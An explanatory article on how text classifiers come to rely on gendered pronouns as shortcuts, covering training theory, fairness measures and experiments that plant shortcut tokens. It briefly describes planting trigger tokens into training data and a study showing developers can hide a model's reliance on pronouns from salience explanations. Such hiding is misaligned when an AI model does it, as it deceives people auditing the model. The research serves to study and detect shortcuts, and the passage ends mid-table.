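# Gendered pronouns as shortcuts in text classification: how reliance is tested, what it does to fairness, and what removes it

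## Text classifiers, shortcut tokens and the three roles of a pronoun

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Spam filters are the most familiar kind. Others mark film reviews as positive or negative, flag abusive comments, or match a short biography to an occupation. Most of the classifiers that researchers now study are neural networks, so nobody writes their rules by hand. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring its outputs closer to the correct labels on a collection of example texts. Much of the research uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or RoBERTa, a later model with the same basic design and more extensive training. Both learn first from large amounts of general text, and researchers then train them further on labelled examples of one task.

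These networks process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "He" and "she" are normally one token each, while a rarer word such as "anaesthetist" may split into several. A network can sometimes reach high accuracy by relying on a single token. If most surgeons in the training texts are men, "he" becomes evidence for "surgeon", and the network may classify a woman who operates on hearts as a nurse.

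Standard training does nothing to prevent this. The procedure, also known as empirical risk minimisation, looks for the network settings θ that make the average error on the training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the i-th text, $y_i$ is its correct label and $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the classifier's output. The loss $\ell$ grows as the output moves further from the correct label. All n examples count equally, and the formula has no term for the reason behind a prediction, so a correct answer based on a description of someone's work lowers the average as much as an equally confident one based on "he".

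### One thousand biographies

Suppose a training set holds biographies of 500 surgeons and 500 nurses. The biographies use "he" for 425 of the surgeons and "she" for 75, and "he" for 50 of the nurses and "she" for 450. Bias in Bios, a large collection of real online biographies, has similar skews. A crude classifier could use only the pronoun, labeling everyone called "he" a surgeon and everyone called "she" a nurse.

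| Group | Training data | Gender-balanced data | Reversed data | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon, "he" | 425 | 250 | 75 | right |
| Surgeon, "she" | 75 | 250 | 425 | wrong |
| Nurse, "he" | 50 | 250 | 450 | wrong |
| Nurse, "she" | 450 | 250 | 50 | right |
| **Accuracy of the rule** | **87.5%** | **50%** | **12.5%** | |

The rule finds every male surgeon and no female surgeons. An ordinary test would not reveal this. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing, and that part has the same skew as the rest, so the rule would score about 87.5% again.

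A classifier that ignored pronouns, used only the described work and was right 85% of the time in each of the four groups would have an average training error of 15%. The pronoun rule's is 12.5%, so a training procedure limited to these two options would select the pronoun rule. Real networks can combine both kinds of evidence, but *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that standard training still favours a strongly correlated attribute when that attribute is easier to learn.

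The pronoun rule is a shortcut, which *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) defines as a decision rule, learned from the training data, that nobody should expect to hold after a slight shift in the data. One example of a slight shift is a hospital with equal numbers of surgeons and nurses, where 60% of the surgeons are men and 80% of the nurses are women. The pronoun rule's accuracy drops to 70% there. A shortcut token is a single token whose presence the model treats as strong evidence for a label, though the task gives no reason to.

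A reversed test set is one in which the link between shortcut and label is the opposite of the link in training. A classifier that relies on the shortcut can score below chance on such a set. One with no useful knowledge would get about half of the reversed biographies right, so a score of 12.5% suggests that the classifier has learned a pattern that now leads to wrong answers. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, built a reversed set for emotion labels. They inserted the word "honestly" into short texts, more frequently as the emotion grew stronger, trained BERT on the result, and then reversed the pattern. BERT's accuracy was 91.4% with the original pattern and 20.3% with the reversed one.

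A less artificial way to expose the same failure is to split the data into groups and report the lowest score. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form one group for each combination of label and suspect attribute. For the biographies, these groups are the four rows of the table. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group, is 0% for the pronoun rule and 85% for the competing classifier that uses the work described.

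Sagawa and colleagues applied the measure to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, and the suspected shortcut was the presence of a negation word. BERT scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% in its worst group. The smallest group, pairs where the second sentence contains a negation and still follows from the first, made up 1,521 of 206,175 training examples, so errors there had little effect on the average.

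### Correlation in the data and reliance in the model

In the invented biographies, the odds of finding "he" are 51 times higher among surgeons than among nurses. This figure describes the data, but it doesn't show whether a trained classifier relies on the pronoun. Reliance is the degree to which changing a feature, with all else fixed, changes the model's output. Swapping "he" and "she" changes the output on all 1,000 biographies for a classifier that follows the pronoun rule, and on none for the classifier that uses only the work described.

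A pattern can be strongly associated with a label in the data without a classifier relying on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) note that the odds ratio between "never" and the label "contradiction" in MultiNLI is 2.86, which leaves open whether BERT uses the word. To test such patterns, they had a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences the same. They then measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. Of the ten patterns that passed their statistical filter, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern with an odds ratio of 10 had no reliable effect on either model.

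The reliance a test finds also depends on how the feature is changed. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) tested whether a BERT sentiment classifier relied on numerical ratings, such as "8/10", in 100 film reviews. Deleting the rating flipped 9% of the predictions. Inverting it, so that a 1 became a 9, flipped 34%. Deletion removes evidence that the rest of the review can often replace, while inversion adds evidence for the wrong answer. This suggests that a classifier's predictions could barely change when "she" is deleted but still change substantially when "he" replaces it.

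### Three roles of a pronoun

Whether a classifier should ignore the pronoun depends on the task. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer two quantities that help decide. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature in an example that has it would change the correct label. The probability of sufficiency, for a given label, is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change the correct label to the given one. Both concern the correct label, so one can often judge them without training a model.

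**The pronoun defines the label.** If the task is to decide whether a text is about a woman, changing "she" to "he" throughout will usually change the right answer, so a classifier should respond to the pronoun. The classifier can still make mistakes, since a biography of a man may use "she" for his mother, but a person would also start with the pronouns.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) separates two ideas often called "spurious correlation". On the stricter view, no single word should predict a label in a language task, so any word that does is spurious. The other view reserves the term for correlations without a direct causal explanation. The strict view fits badly here because it would count even the words that express the answer as spurious.

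Sentiment analysis has the same structure, with words like "brilliant" in place of pronouns. Ravuru and Srivastava found sentiment words with odds ratios of about 5 in two collections of film reviews, and BERT relied on none of the 13 they could test. They explain this result by arguing that such words correlate with the label because they are what the task measures. The experiment used one model and one training run, and the edits preserved the overall sentiment, so it mostly shows that BERT's predictions did not depend on any one of these words.

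**The pronoun is irrelevant but correlated.** Occupation is the standard case. Swapping the pronouns in a surgeon's biography doesn't change the person's occupation, so the pronoun's necessity and sufficiency for the label are both zero. Joshi and colleagues give the parallel example of a film review that mentions Spielberg, where substituting another director's name doesn't change the reviewer's opinion.

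Using the pronoun here is suspect but harder to call a plain mistake, because the correlation may hold in the real world. A biography might say only that its subject works at a hospital and that "she" keeps two dogs. In the invented data, 450 of the 525 people called "she" are nurses, so "nurse" is much more likely to be correct than any other label. The objection is that a female surgeon then gets the wrong label because of other women's jobs.

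Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, show that the research literature has no single answer to cases like this. They sorted 287 papers by the reasons given for calling a correlation spurious, and a paper could fall under more than one reason.

- 126 papers objected that the correlation would not hold on new data.
- 104 objected that it was irrelevant to the task.
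- 80 objected that it was harmful.
- 53 objected that a human would not use it.
- Only 12 relied on a causal definition.

A pronoun used to predict occupation fails the test of relevance, and it also fails the test of harm where its errors fall on women in male-dominated jobs. Yet it may well generalise, at least to new data from the same labour market, and many people make the same guess. In Bell and Wang's example, most nurses worldwide are women and most chief executives of large American companies are men, but one can still fault an image generator that draws only female nurses and male chief executives. Someone who defends the pronoun as informative and someone who attacks it as unfair may therefore agree on every number but disagree about what the classifier is for.

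**The pronoun must be read as grammar.** In "Anna phoned David because she needed help", a system needs the pronoun's gender to work out that "she" refers to Anna. In "The surgeon phoned the nurse because she needed help", the pronoun's gender doesn't show which person is meant. "She" is more likely to be the surgeon, since people who need help tend to be the ones who call. A system that answers "the nurse" because nurses are usually women is using the pronoun as an occupational shortcut, even though the task and the token are the same as in the first example.

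A model is thus partly right to use the pronoun. In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, the pronoun is necessary but not sufficient, like the word "not" in an inference task, because a model needs it to judge the sentence but should not rely on it alone. This changes how researchers can test a model. For occupation, they can swap the pronoun and expect the same answer. With Anna and David, the swap should change the answer, so they have to hold the pronoun fixed and vary the words around it, which introduces difficulties unrelated to the pronoun.

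Joshi and colleagues found this problem with word overlap between sentences, which is also necessary but not sufficient. They gave RoBERTa pairs that shared nearly all their words although the second sentence did not follow from the first. It got 56.2% right on one set of such pairs and 93.6% on another, because the harder set also required grammar that was rare in training. They also found that erasing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance. Deleting pronouns may be a reasonable precaution in a biography classifier, but a system that resolves references needs them.

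### Where the idea came from

The study of shortcuts in text grew largely out of natural language inference. Crowd workers wrote much of the data by reading one sentence and inventing others that followed from it, contradicted it, or did neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the invented sentences alone, which should have made the task impossible. It still got 67% right on SNLI, a large collection, and about 53% on MultiNLI, where always giving the most common label would have scored around 35%.

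The workers' habits left clues, which Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artifacts. To write a contradiction, people often added "no" or "never". To write a sentence that followed from the one they were given, they often removed detail, including gender, so a scene with a woman and two men became "at least three people". Gururangan and colleagues also point out that the obvious fix, removing the examples that a simple classifier can guess, can create new clues. If one removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mainly in the other two classes and becomes a clue to those.

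Clues in the data did not yet show which rule a given model had learned. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test for this. HANS targets three rules of thumb, and the broadest is that one sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other. This rule usually holds in MultiNLI, where 2,158 training examples support it and 261 contradict it. HANS contains many pairs where it fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Four models with good MultiNLI scores, including BERT, mostly scored under 10% on the pairs where the rules of thumb fail, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 0% on pairs that differed only in having the subject and object swapped.

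In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped these findings with similar ones from image recognition under the name "shortcut learning". In their toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learns the positions instead of the shapes, so it passes a test with the same layout but does no better than chance when the shapes move. Many rules fit the training data, fewer also pass a test from the same source, and fewer still work when the data change systematically. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" only for rules that pass the ordinary test but fail after such a change, and they argue that tests on changed data should become routine.

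Those papers introduced the terms, but their scores are for older models. In the 2026 experiments of Ravuru and Srivastava, BERT with standard training got about 52% on HANS as a whole and RoBERTa got 74%. But RoBERTa did slightly worse than BERT on online comments labeled for toxicity, where mentions of identity groups are associated with the toxic label. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 59.0% for BERT. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that larger language models from the Llama family were not reliably more robust than smaller ones.

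Ravuru and Srivastava also automated the search for shortcuts, using a language model to generate candidate patterns and statistical tests to filter them. On the toxicity data, the search recovered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, missing "male" and "female".

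## Theory: why training settles on a predictive token

The pronoun rule for the thousand invented biographies treats "he" as settling the matter. Real classifiers weigh several clues at once, and one of the simplest, logistic regression, does so by adding up a weight for each word:

$$s(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad P(\text{surgeon} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(x)}}$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if word $j$ occurs in the biography and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the word's weight. The score $s$ is the logarithm of the odds of "surgeon", so a positive score favours "surgeon" and zero means an even chance. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.

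If the pronoun is the only clue, the weights with the lowest loss simply reproduce the frequencies in the data. "He" occurs in 85% of the surgeons' biographies and 10% of the nurses', so

$$w_{\text{he}} = \ln\frac{0.85}{0.10} \approx 2.14, \qquad w_{\text{she}} = \ln\frac{0.15}{0.90} \approx -1.79$$

A score of 2.14 corresponds to a probability of 89.5%, which is the share of surgeons among the 475 people called "he". The difference between the two weights, 3.93, is the logarithm of the odds ratio of 51 from the previous section.

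Suppose the classifier also uses the word "transplant", which occurs in 15% of surgeons' biographies and 3% of nurses', regardless of gender, and so has a weight of ln 5, or 1.61. A biography with "he" and "transplant" scores 3.75, a 97.7% chance of "surgeon". One with "she" and "transplant" scores −0.18, a 45.5% chance, so the classifier predicts "nurse". That probability is correct, since 45.5% of the women in this data whose biographies mention transplants are surgeons, but the classifier misclassifies every one of those surgeons.

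### Why the pronoun gets ahead

Training reaches these weights through many small adjustments. At each step, a word's weight moves in proportion to the summed errors on the texts that contain it. All weights start at zero, so every biography gets a probability of 50% and every error is one half. The 425 surgeons' biographies that contain "he" push its weight up and the 50 nurses' biographies push it down, for a net push of 187.5. If "suture" occurs in 40 surgeons' biographies and no nurse's, its net push is 20. The weight of "he" therefore grows about nine times as fast at first, even though "suture" identifies surgeons without error.

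The pronouns' early lead then slows learning on "suture". Suppose 34 of the 40 biographies with "suture" are of men and six of women. Once the pronoun weights have reached 2.14 and −1.79, the classifier already gives the men an 89.5% probability of being surgeons, so each contributes an error of only 0.105. The push on "suture" drops from 20 to 8.7, and the six women supply more than half of it. With fewer women among the surgeons, the push would be even smaller.

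Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation and proved a bound on it for a small network. In their set-up, one feature occurs in every example of a class and another in only a fraction λ of them, while the other class contains neither. Training stops once the network reaches a chosen confidence. The network then gives an example with only the rarer feature at most λ times the log odds it gives for the common feature. If λ is 0.1 and the chosen confidence is 99.99%, the network assigns such an example a probability of at most 72% of belonging to the correct class, even though the rarer feature occurs only in that class.

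They also tried an extreme case with photographs, brightening all the dogs and darkening all the cats. A standard network classified every altered test picture correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. The altered pictures still showed whiskers and ears, but the network relied on brightness because it was enough to tell the two animals apart.

More training doesn't always repair this. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) trained a network to separate two classes of points on a plane, then shifted the points slightly so that horizontal position alone could just separate the classes. The network trained on the shifted points ignored vertical position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting made no difference. For very wide networks with two interacting features, they proved that strengthening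 the dominant feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. They note that ignoring weak features can be useful, since it leaves the network fewer accidents of the training data to memorise. It is a problem when the dominant feature no longer predicts the class.

Simplicity, like frequency, can give a feature an advantage in training. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. The researchers trained networks on images that stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always a zero with a car and a one with a truck, so that either half gave the answer. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles had no effect. In synthetic data, networks still relied exclusively on the simple feature when it could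 reach only 95% accuracy and the complex ones could reach 100%.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate the two properties at work here. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was less reliable but easier to extract, because they had multiplied its signal. Some reliance on the shortcut was justified, since it carried information, so they measured only the excess:

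$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

When a shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong in the input, networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did, and this excess grew with depth. Linear models showed little excess, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. The weight of 2.14 for "he" is therefore roughly what the data justify, and a deep network may rely on the word more than that.

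Pronouns look highly available because they are short, come in few forms and usually recur several times in a biography. Hermann and colleagues expect repetition to make a feature more available, but their experiments used synthetic data and images, so extending this to pronouns is an inference. Research on language models gives it some support. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports an earlier finding by Lovering and colleagues that how easily a feature can be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence the later training data give both predict its influence on a model. Availability and predictivity may also be hard to separate in practice, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label.

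Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to pronouns in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They paired typically male occupations from Bias in Bios with typically female ones, strengthened the link between gender and occupation in training, and reversed it in the test. Standard training scored an average of 28.3% on the five pairs with the most similar biographies and 58.4% on the five with the least similar. Scores ranged from 8.4% for attorneys against paralegals to 77.3% for rappers against paralegals.

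We would expect this pattern if gender matters most where the descriptions of the work are hard to tell apart. But semantic distance doesn't explain everything, since rapper and psychologist scored only 39.8% despite being among the least similar pairs. Grunenwald and colleagues also deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the examples and trained only the last layer, so the scores don't carry over to ordinary classifiers. And they reversed gender as a whole, which words other than pronouns can also reveal.

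### Whether any single word should predict a label

The strict view of spurious correlations, that no single word should predict a label, comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) in *Competency Problems*. They call a task a competency problem if it meets this condition, which with two labels means that $p(y \mid x_i)$ is 0.5 for every word $x_i$. They argue that language understanding should count as a competency problem because context can always change what a word indicates. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but it can also appear after a negation or in a sarcastic remark, so a competent reader doesn't decide from that word alone.

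Real data violate this condition, and Gardner and colleagues offer a simple model of how this happens. A collector draws examples from an ideal source and, with probability $r_i$, discards each one that combines feature $x_i$ with the "wrong" label. Among the remaining examples that contain the feature, the share with the favoured label is $1/(2 - r_i)$. To get the invented biographies from a balanced source, the collector would have to discard about 88% of the nurses called "he". Collecting more data the same way doesn't help, because the share stays the same while the statistical evidence for the imbalance grows.

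Their test for such deviations is a z-statistic, which compares the observed share $\hat{p}$ with the expected share $p_0$ among the n examples that contain the word:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

For "he", $\hat{p}$ is 425/475, or 0.895, and $p_0$ is 0.5, so

$$z = \frac{0.895 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/475}} \approx 17.2$$

Gardner and colleagues tested the 28,000 words in SNLI and, after correcting for the number of tests, used a z threshold of about 5. "He" is far above that. But z depends on both the strength of a correlation and the amount of data. A word that went with "surgeon" only 55% of the time would reach the same z as "he" if it occurred in about 30,000 biographies.

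Weak correlations can still influence a model if they are frequent. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for the "neutral" label were "for" and "to", which don't look suspicious. Gardner and colleagues gave trained models single-word inputs and compared words with high and low z. On SNLI, the average probability of the associated label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-z words. On RTE, a smaller inference dataset, the difference was 2.2 points. Single-word inputs are unlike the training data, so these figures are better evidence of an association inside the model than of errors on real sentences.

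The test also flags "suture", which occurs in 40 biographies, all of surgeons, and so has a z of 6.3. Gardner and colleagues would accept this result. They grant that such words are useful to a system that only needs accurate labels, but object to treating them as evidence that a machine understands language. Someone building an occupation classifier, however, needs to know which words are shortcuts, and the test doesn't distinguish "he" from "suture".

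Eisenstein's reply in *Informativeness and Invariance* starts from the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive sentiment. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

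A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose exactly half of the positive and half of the negative sentences in a set of reviews use a negation, so "wasn't disappointing" is as common as "was great". Neither the negation nor the adjective then predicts the sentiment by itself, although changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein shows that even a toy grammar satisfies Gardner and colleagues' condition only when several such proportions balance perfectly. A correlation is therefore a reason to examine a word, but deciding whether the word is a threat requires knowledge of the task. The correlations worth removing are those where changing the word should not change the label, as with the pronoun in a surgeon's biography.

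Joshi and colleagues reach a similar position using the concepts of necessity and sufficiency. They trained RoBERTa on natural language inference data in which the labels were equally common within each group of examples. When the groups differed only in whether a sentence ended in "!!", a model trained on one group did about as well on the other. When the groups differed in word overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. This is because word overlap, unlike the exclamation marks, affects what a model must know to answer. By this reasoning, balancing the data should help more when pronouns are a shortcut to occupation labels than when a system must interpret them as part of the grammar.

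### Three origins of a correlation

How long a shortcut keeps working depends on where it came from. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three origins, building on the causal analysis in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021).

The label may cause the feature. Grunenwald and colleagues simulated this by inserting "moon" or "sun" throughout book reviews according to their label. In biographies, the job would have to determine the pronoun. This can happen in text about no one in particular, as when a writer calls an unnamed surgeon "he" out of habit, but not in text about a real, named person.

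A common cause may produce both the pronoun and the occupation, and this explanation fits real biographies best. A person's gender determines which pronoun a biographer is likely to use, and it also affects the person's occupation through schooling, hiring and other people's expectations. The correlation then exists in the labour market as well as in the dataset, and it will weaken as the labour market changes.

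The way data are selected may create or exaggerate the link between pronouns and occupations. Suppose 60% of surgeons are men, but male surgeons are nearly four times as likely as female surgeons to have a biography online. Men will then make up 85% of the surgeons in the biographies. A classifier trained on these biographies would overestimate the link when used on a hospital's full staff list. Common cause and selection probably both contribute to the link in collections of online biographies. Comparing the share of women in each occupation in the biographies with employment statistics would give some idea of how much of the link comes from selection.

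Standard training exploits shortcuts of all three origins. Grunenwald and colleagues built shortcuts of each origin into three text collections. Accuracy was between 74% and 93% on data like the training data, and it fell to between 12% and 76% when they reversed the shortcut. No origin was reliably harmless. When the shortcut came from selection, accuracy after the reversal was 76% on news articles but 21% on film plots.

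### How dates come to predict pronouns

Selection can also link gender to things that have almost nothing to do with it. Girls made up about half of births in both 1850 and 1950. But suppose an encyclopedia has entries for ten men and one woman born in 1850, and for ten men and four women born in 1950. Women make up 9% of the earlier entries and 29% of the later ones, so birth year helps predict gender within the encyclopedia. Statisticians call this collider bias. Birth year and gender both affect who gets an entry, and looking only at the entries makes the two correlated.

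McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, both trained partly on Wikipedia. The models filled in the blank in plain sentences such as "___ was a teenager, in 1953", with years ranging from 1801 to 2011. Later years made female pronouns more likely, with correlations above 0.75 in both models. The results were similar but somewhat weaker for the names of 20 countries, ordered by an index of gender equality.

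McMilin also tested the names of Reddit forums, ordered by their share of female commenters. Unlike BERT's training data, RoBERTa's included web pages that Reddit users had shared. The link between forum and pronoun was five to ten times weaker in BERT than in RoBERTa, as expected if the selection of training data caused it. However, some forum topics are themselves gendered, and McMilin asks for more robust tests. The result for dates also has another possible explanation, since older writing often used "he" for people in general.

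Such links are a concern for occupation classifiers because a year that helps a model guess the pronoun can also act as a proxy for gender after the pronouns are deleted.

### From tendency to a particular model

This theory can't be used to determine whether a given trained model relies on a given token, because the proofs assume very wide networks, cleanly separable classes or only two features. A language model trained on biographies has already been trained on a large amount of general text, and the biographies contain thousands of overlapping clues. One can calculate the log odds of "he" from the data, but not the weight a particular network will give it.

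Models trained on the same data differ in which patterns they rely on, and even copies of one model can differ if their training starts from different random numbers. Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT relied on patterns associated with the "contradiction" label in MultiNLI and that RoBERTa did not, although the patterns were equally predictive for both. In film reviews, BERT relied on none of the individual sentiment words they could test, and retraining it to discount those words brought no improvement. For an occupation classifier, a z of 17 for "he" is a good reason to test the model by changing the pronoun or the training data and measuring what happens to the output.

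## Experiments that plant a shortcut token on purpose

In real biographies, "he" appears alongside other signs of gender, such as a mention of a wife or a men's sports team. A classifier that favours "surgeon" for men might rely on any of these signs. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by inserting a shortcut token into the training texts themselves. They choose which label to pair it with and place it at random so that no other word is correlated with it. If the trained classifier then predicts that label when the token appears in new texts, they know it relies on the token.

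Researchers who plant a token can vary how frequent or reliable it is and measure how much frequency or reliability a model needs before relying on it. Because they know which token is the shortcut, they can also grade salience methods, which score each token by its supposed importance to a prediction. A good method should rank the planted token at the top.

### Building data with a known answer

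Bastings and colleagues wanted to grade salience methods, so they needed to know the correct answer. They started from three datasets with two labels each: single sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments marked as toxic or not. They invented tokens such as "#0" and "#1" that never occur in the original texts, so no original example could contradict the shortcut. They planted three types of shortcut.

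- **Single token.** "#0" indicates label 0 and "#1" indicates label 1.
- **Token in context.** "#0" and "#1" indicate the label only if another special token occurs in the same text.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens occur, and whichever comes first indicates the label.

The two-token types imitate real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" means little without the words after it.

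To make a synthetic example with an ordered pair, they drew a random text from the original data, inserted the tokens in a random order at random positions, and gave the text the label that the tokens indicate. These examples made each dataset 20% larger.

Because the researchers change the labels, a classifier can reduce its training error by using the tokens. Suppose the original data hold 10,000 reviews, half positive, and the researchers add 2,000 synthetic ones. About 1,000 of the new labels will contradict the review. A classifier that ignored the tokens would get those wrong even if it judged every review perfectly, while one that followed the tokens where they occur and the review everywhere else could get all 12,000 right.

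For the two-token types, Bastings and colleagues also inserted just one of the tokens into some of the original texts, leaving the labels unchanged. Without these insertions, any odd symbol would have marked a text as synthetic, and the model might have treated such texts as a separate kind of input.

They then checked the result on a test set in which every text contains the shortcut. BERT models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% for all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text word by word, scored at least 99.8%. The same networks trained only on the original data scored 50%.

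Both results are needed. A score near 100% shows that the model can predict the labels, but it might have used other words to do so. The 50% score rules this out, because a network that had learned the original task well could still only guess the labels. Bastings and colleagues got very similar results on test sets where the tokens always contradicted the original label.

The planted shortcut lowered accuracy on the original test sets by an average of no more than 0.6 percentage points, so a developer who tested only on ordinary reviews would not have noticed a problem.

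### Pronouns as the planted token

Unlike a pronoun, the token "#0" has no meaning outside the experiment. Pezeshkpour and colleagues turned pronouns into a shortcut for the sentiment of film reviews. They kept male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones, and replaced the others with "they", "them" and "their". They broke this link in the test set. They also built one similar dataset with six neutral adjectives and another with six common first names, and used all three to study whether people could discover the shortcut.

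Even this simple edit can introduce errors, since replacing only the pronoun turns "she is" into "they is". If film reviews use "he" more often than "she", the negative reviews would contain more of these errors, which would become a second clue. A planted pronoun therefore needs the same check as "#0": a model without access to the shortcut should do no better than it did before.

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) set up two tasks in which they expected models to need pronouns. They mainly wanted to show that a developer can hide a model's use of such words from one kind of salience method, but the tasks are informative in themselves.

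The first uses 9,017 training biographies from Wikipedia. Pruthi and colleagues labelled each one "female" or "male" purely by its pronouns, and discarded any biography with no gendered pronouns or with both kinds. Because the pronouns define the label, relying on them is correct.

The other task is to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using biographies from Bias in Bios. Pruthi and colleagues chose these occupations because the biographies use similar words and over 80% of the surgeons are men. They kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and a tenth of the male physicians. In a group of 80 male and 20 female surgeons, this would leave 80 men and two women, raising the share of men to about 98%.

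| Network | Gender task, with pronouns | Gender task, without | Occupation task, with pronouns | Occupation task, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors with attention | 100% | 66.8% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| LSTM with attention | 100% | 63.3% | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| BERT | 100% | 72.8% | 97.2% | 95.0% |

On the gender task, BERT loses 27 points without the pronouns but still does better than the two simpler networks, probably because it makes more use of other words that suggest gender. On the occupation task, Pruthi and colleagues summarise the loss as a fall from 96.4% to 93.8%, and BERT loses only 2.2 points. This small loss does not establish that pronouns matter little for telling surgeons from physicians.

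### Why a small drop can hide heavy reliance

A test set with the same kind of skew as the training data might hold 490 male and 10 female surgeons, and 45 male and 455 female physicians. A classifier that used only the pronoun would get 945 of the 1,000 right, or 94.5%. If a classifier that used only the work described got 94% right in every group, replacing the pronoun classifier with it would lower accuracy by half a percentage point.

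On a reversed test set, however, the pronoun classifier would score 5.5%, while the work classifier would still score 94%. A classifier can therefore rely completely on the pronoun and still differ from the work classifier by only half a point of accuracy on the original test set, because the female surgeons and male physicians whom the shortcut harms make up only 5.5% of that set.

The comparison has another problem. The lower scores come from models trained on anonymised text, and these models could learn to use whatever other evidence the biographies offer. The drop therefore measures how much the pronoun adds to that evidence, not how a model that had learned from the pronoun would respond if someone changed it. Measuring that response requires keeping the trained model and swapping the pronouns, or testing it on reversed data.

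The anonymised biographies may also reveal gender. Removing most female surgeons makes every sign of gender more predictive, including mentions of a women's college or a husband, so some of BERT's 95.0% accuracy could come from such proxies. Pruthi and colleagues are right that their models use gender indicators, since accuracy improves with them, but the 2.6-point gain is a poor measure of how much the models rely on them.

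### How rare and how unreliable a planted name can be

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) criticise earlier planted shortcuts, including those of Bastings and colleagues and Pezeshkpour and colleagues, as extreme cases that give limited insight into a shortcut's effect. Their dataset, ActorCorr, uses actors' names in film reviews as the shortcut. They used a program to find the names, then replaced some with the name of an actor who appears only in positive training reviews or of another who appears only in negative ones. The substitutes match the original actor's gender, so the pronouns in the review still fit.

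GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, was trained on 24,862 reviews, each shortened to about two sentences. Each of the roughly 10,000 test reviews has three versions: one with the original actor's name, one with the name linked to positive reviews, and one with the name linked to negative reviews. Since only the name differs, any difference in accuracy between versions comes from the name.

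Their measure is the Anti-Correlated Accuracy Change, or ACAC. It is the average loss of accuracy when the name indicates the wrong label:

$$\text{ACAC} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c \in \{\text{pos},\,\text{neg}\}} \left[\text{Acc}(X^{c}_{\text{og}}) - \text{Acc}(X^{c}_{\text{ac}})\right]$$

Here $X^{c}_{\text{og}}$ is the set of reviews of class $c$ with their original actors, and $X^{c}_{\text{ac}}$ is the same set with the actor linked to the opposite class. The accuracies below are averages over four training runs with planted names in 0.3% of the training reviews.

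| Test reviews | Actor linked to positive | Original actor | Actor linked to negative |
|---|---|---|---|
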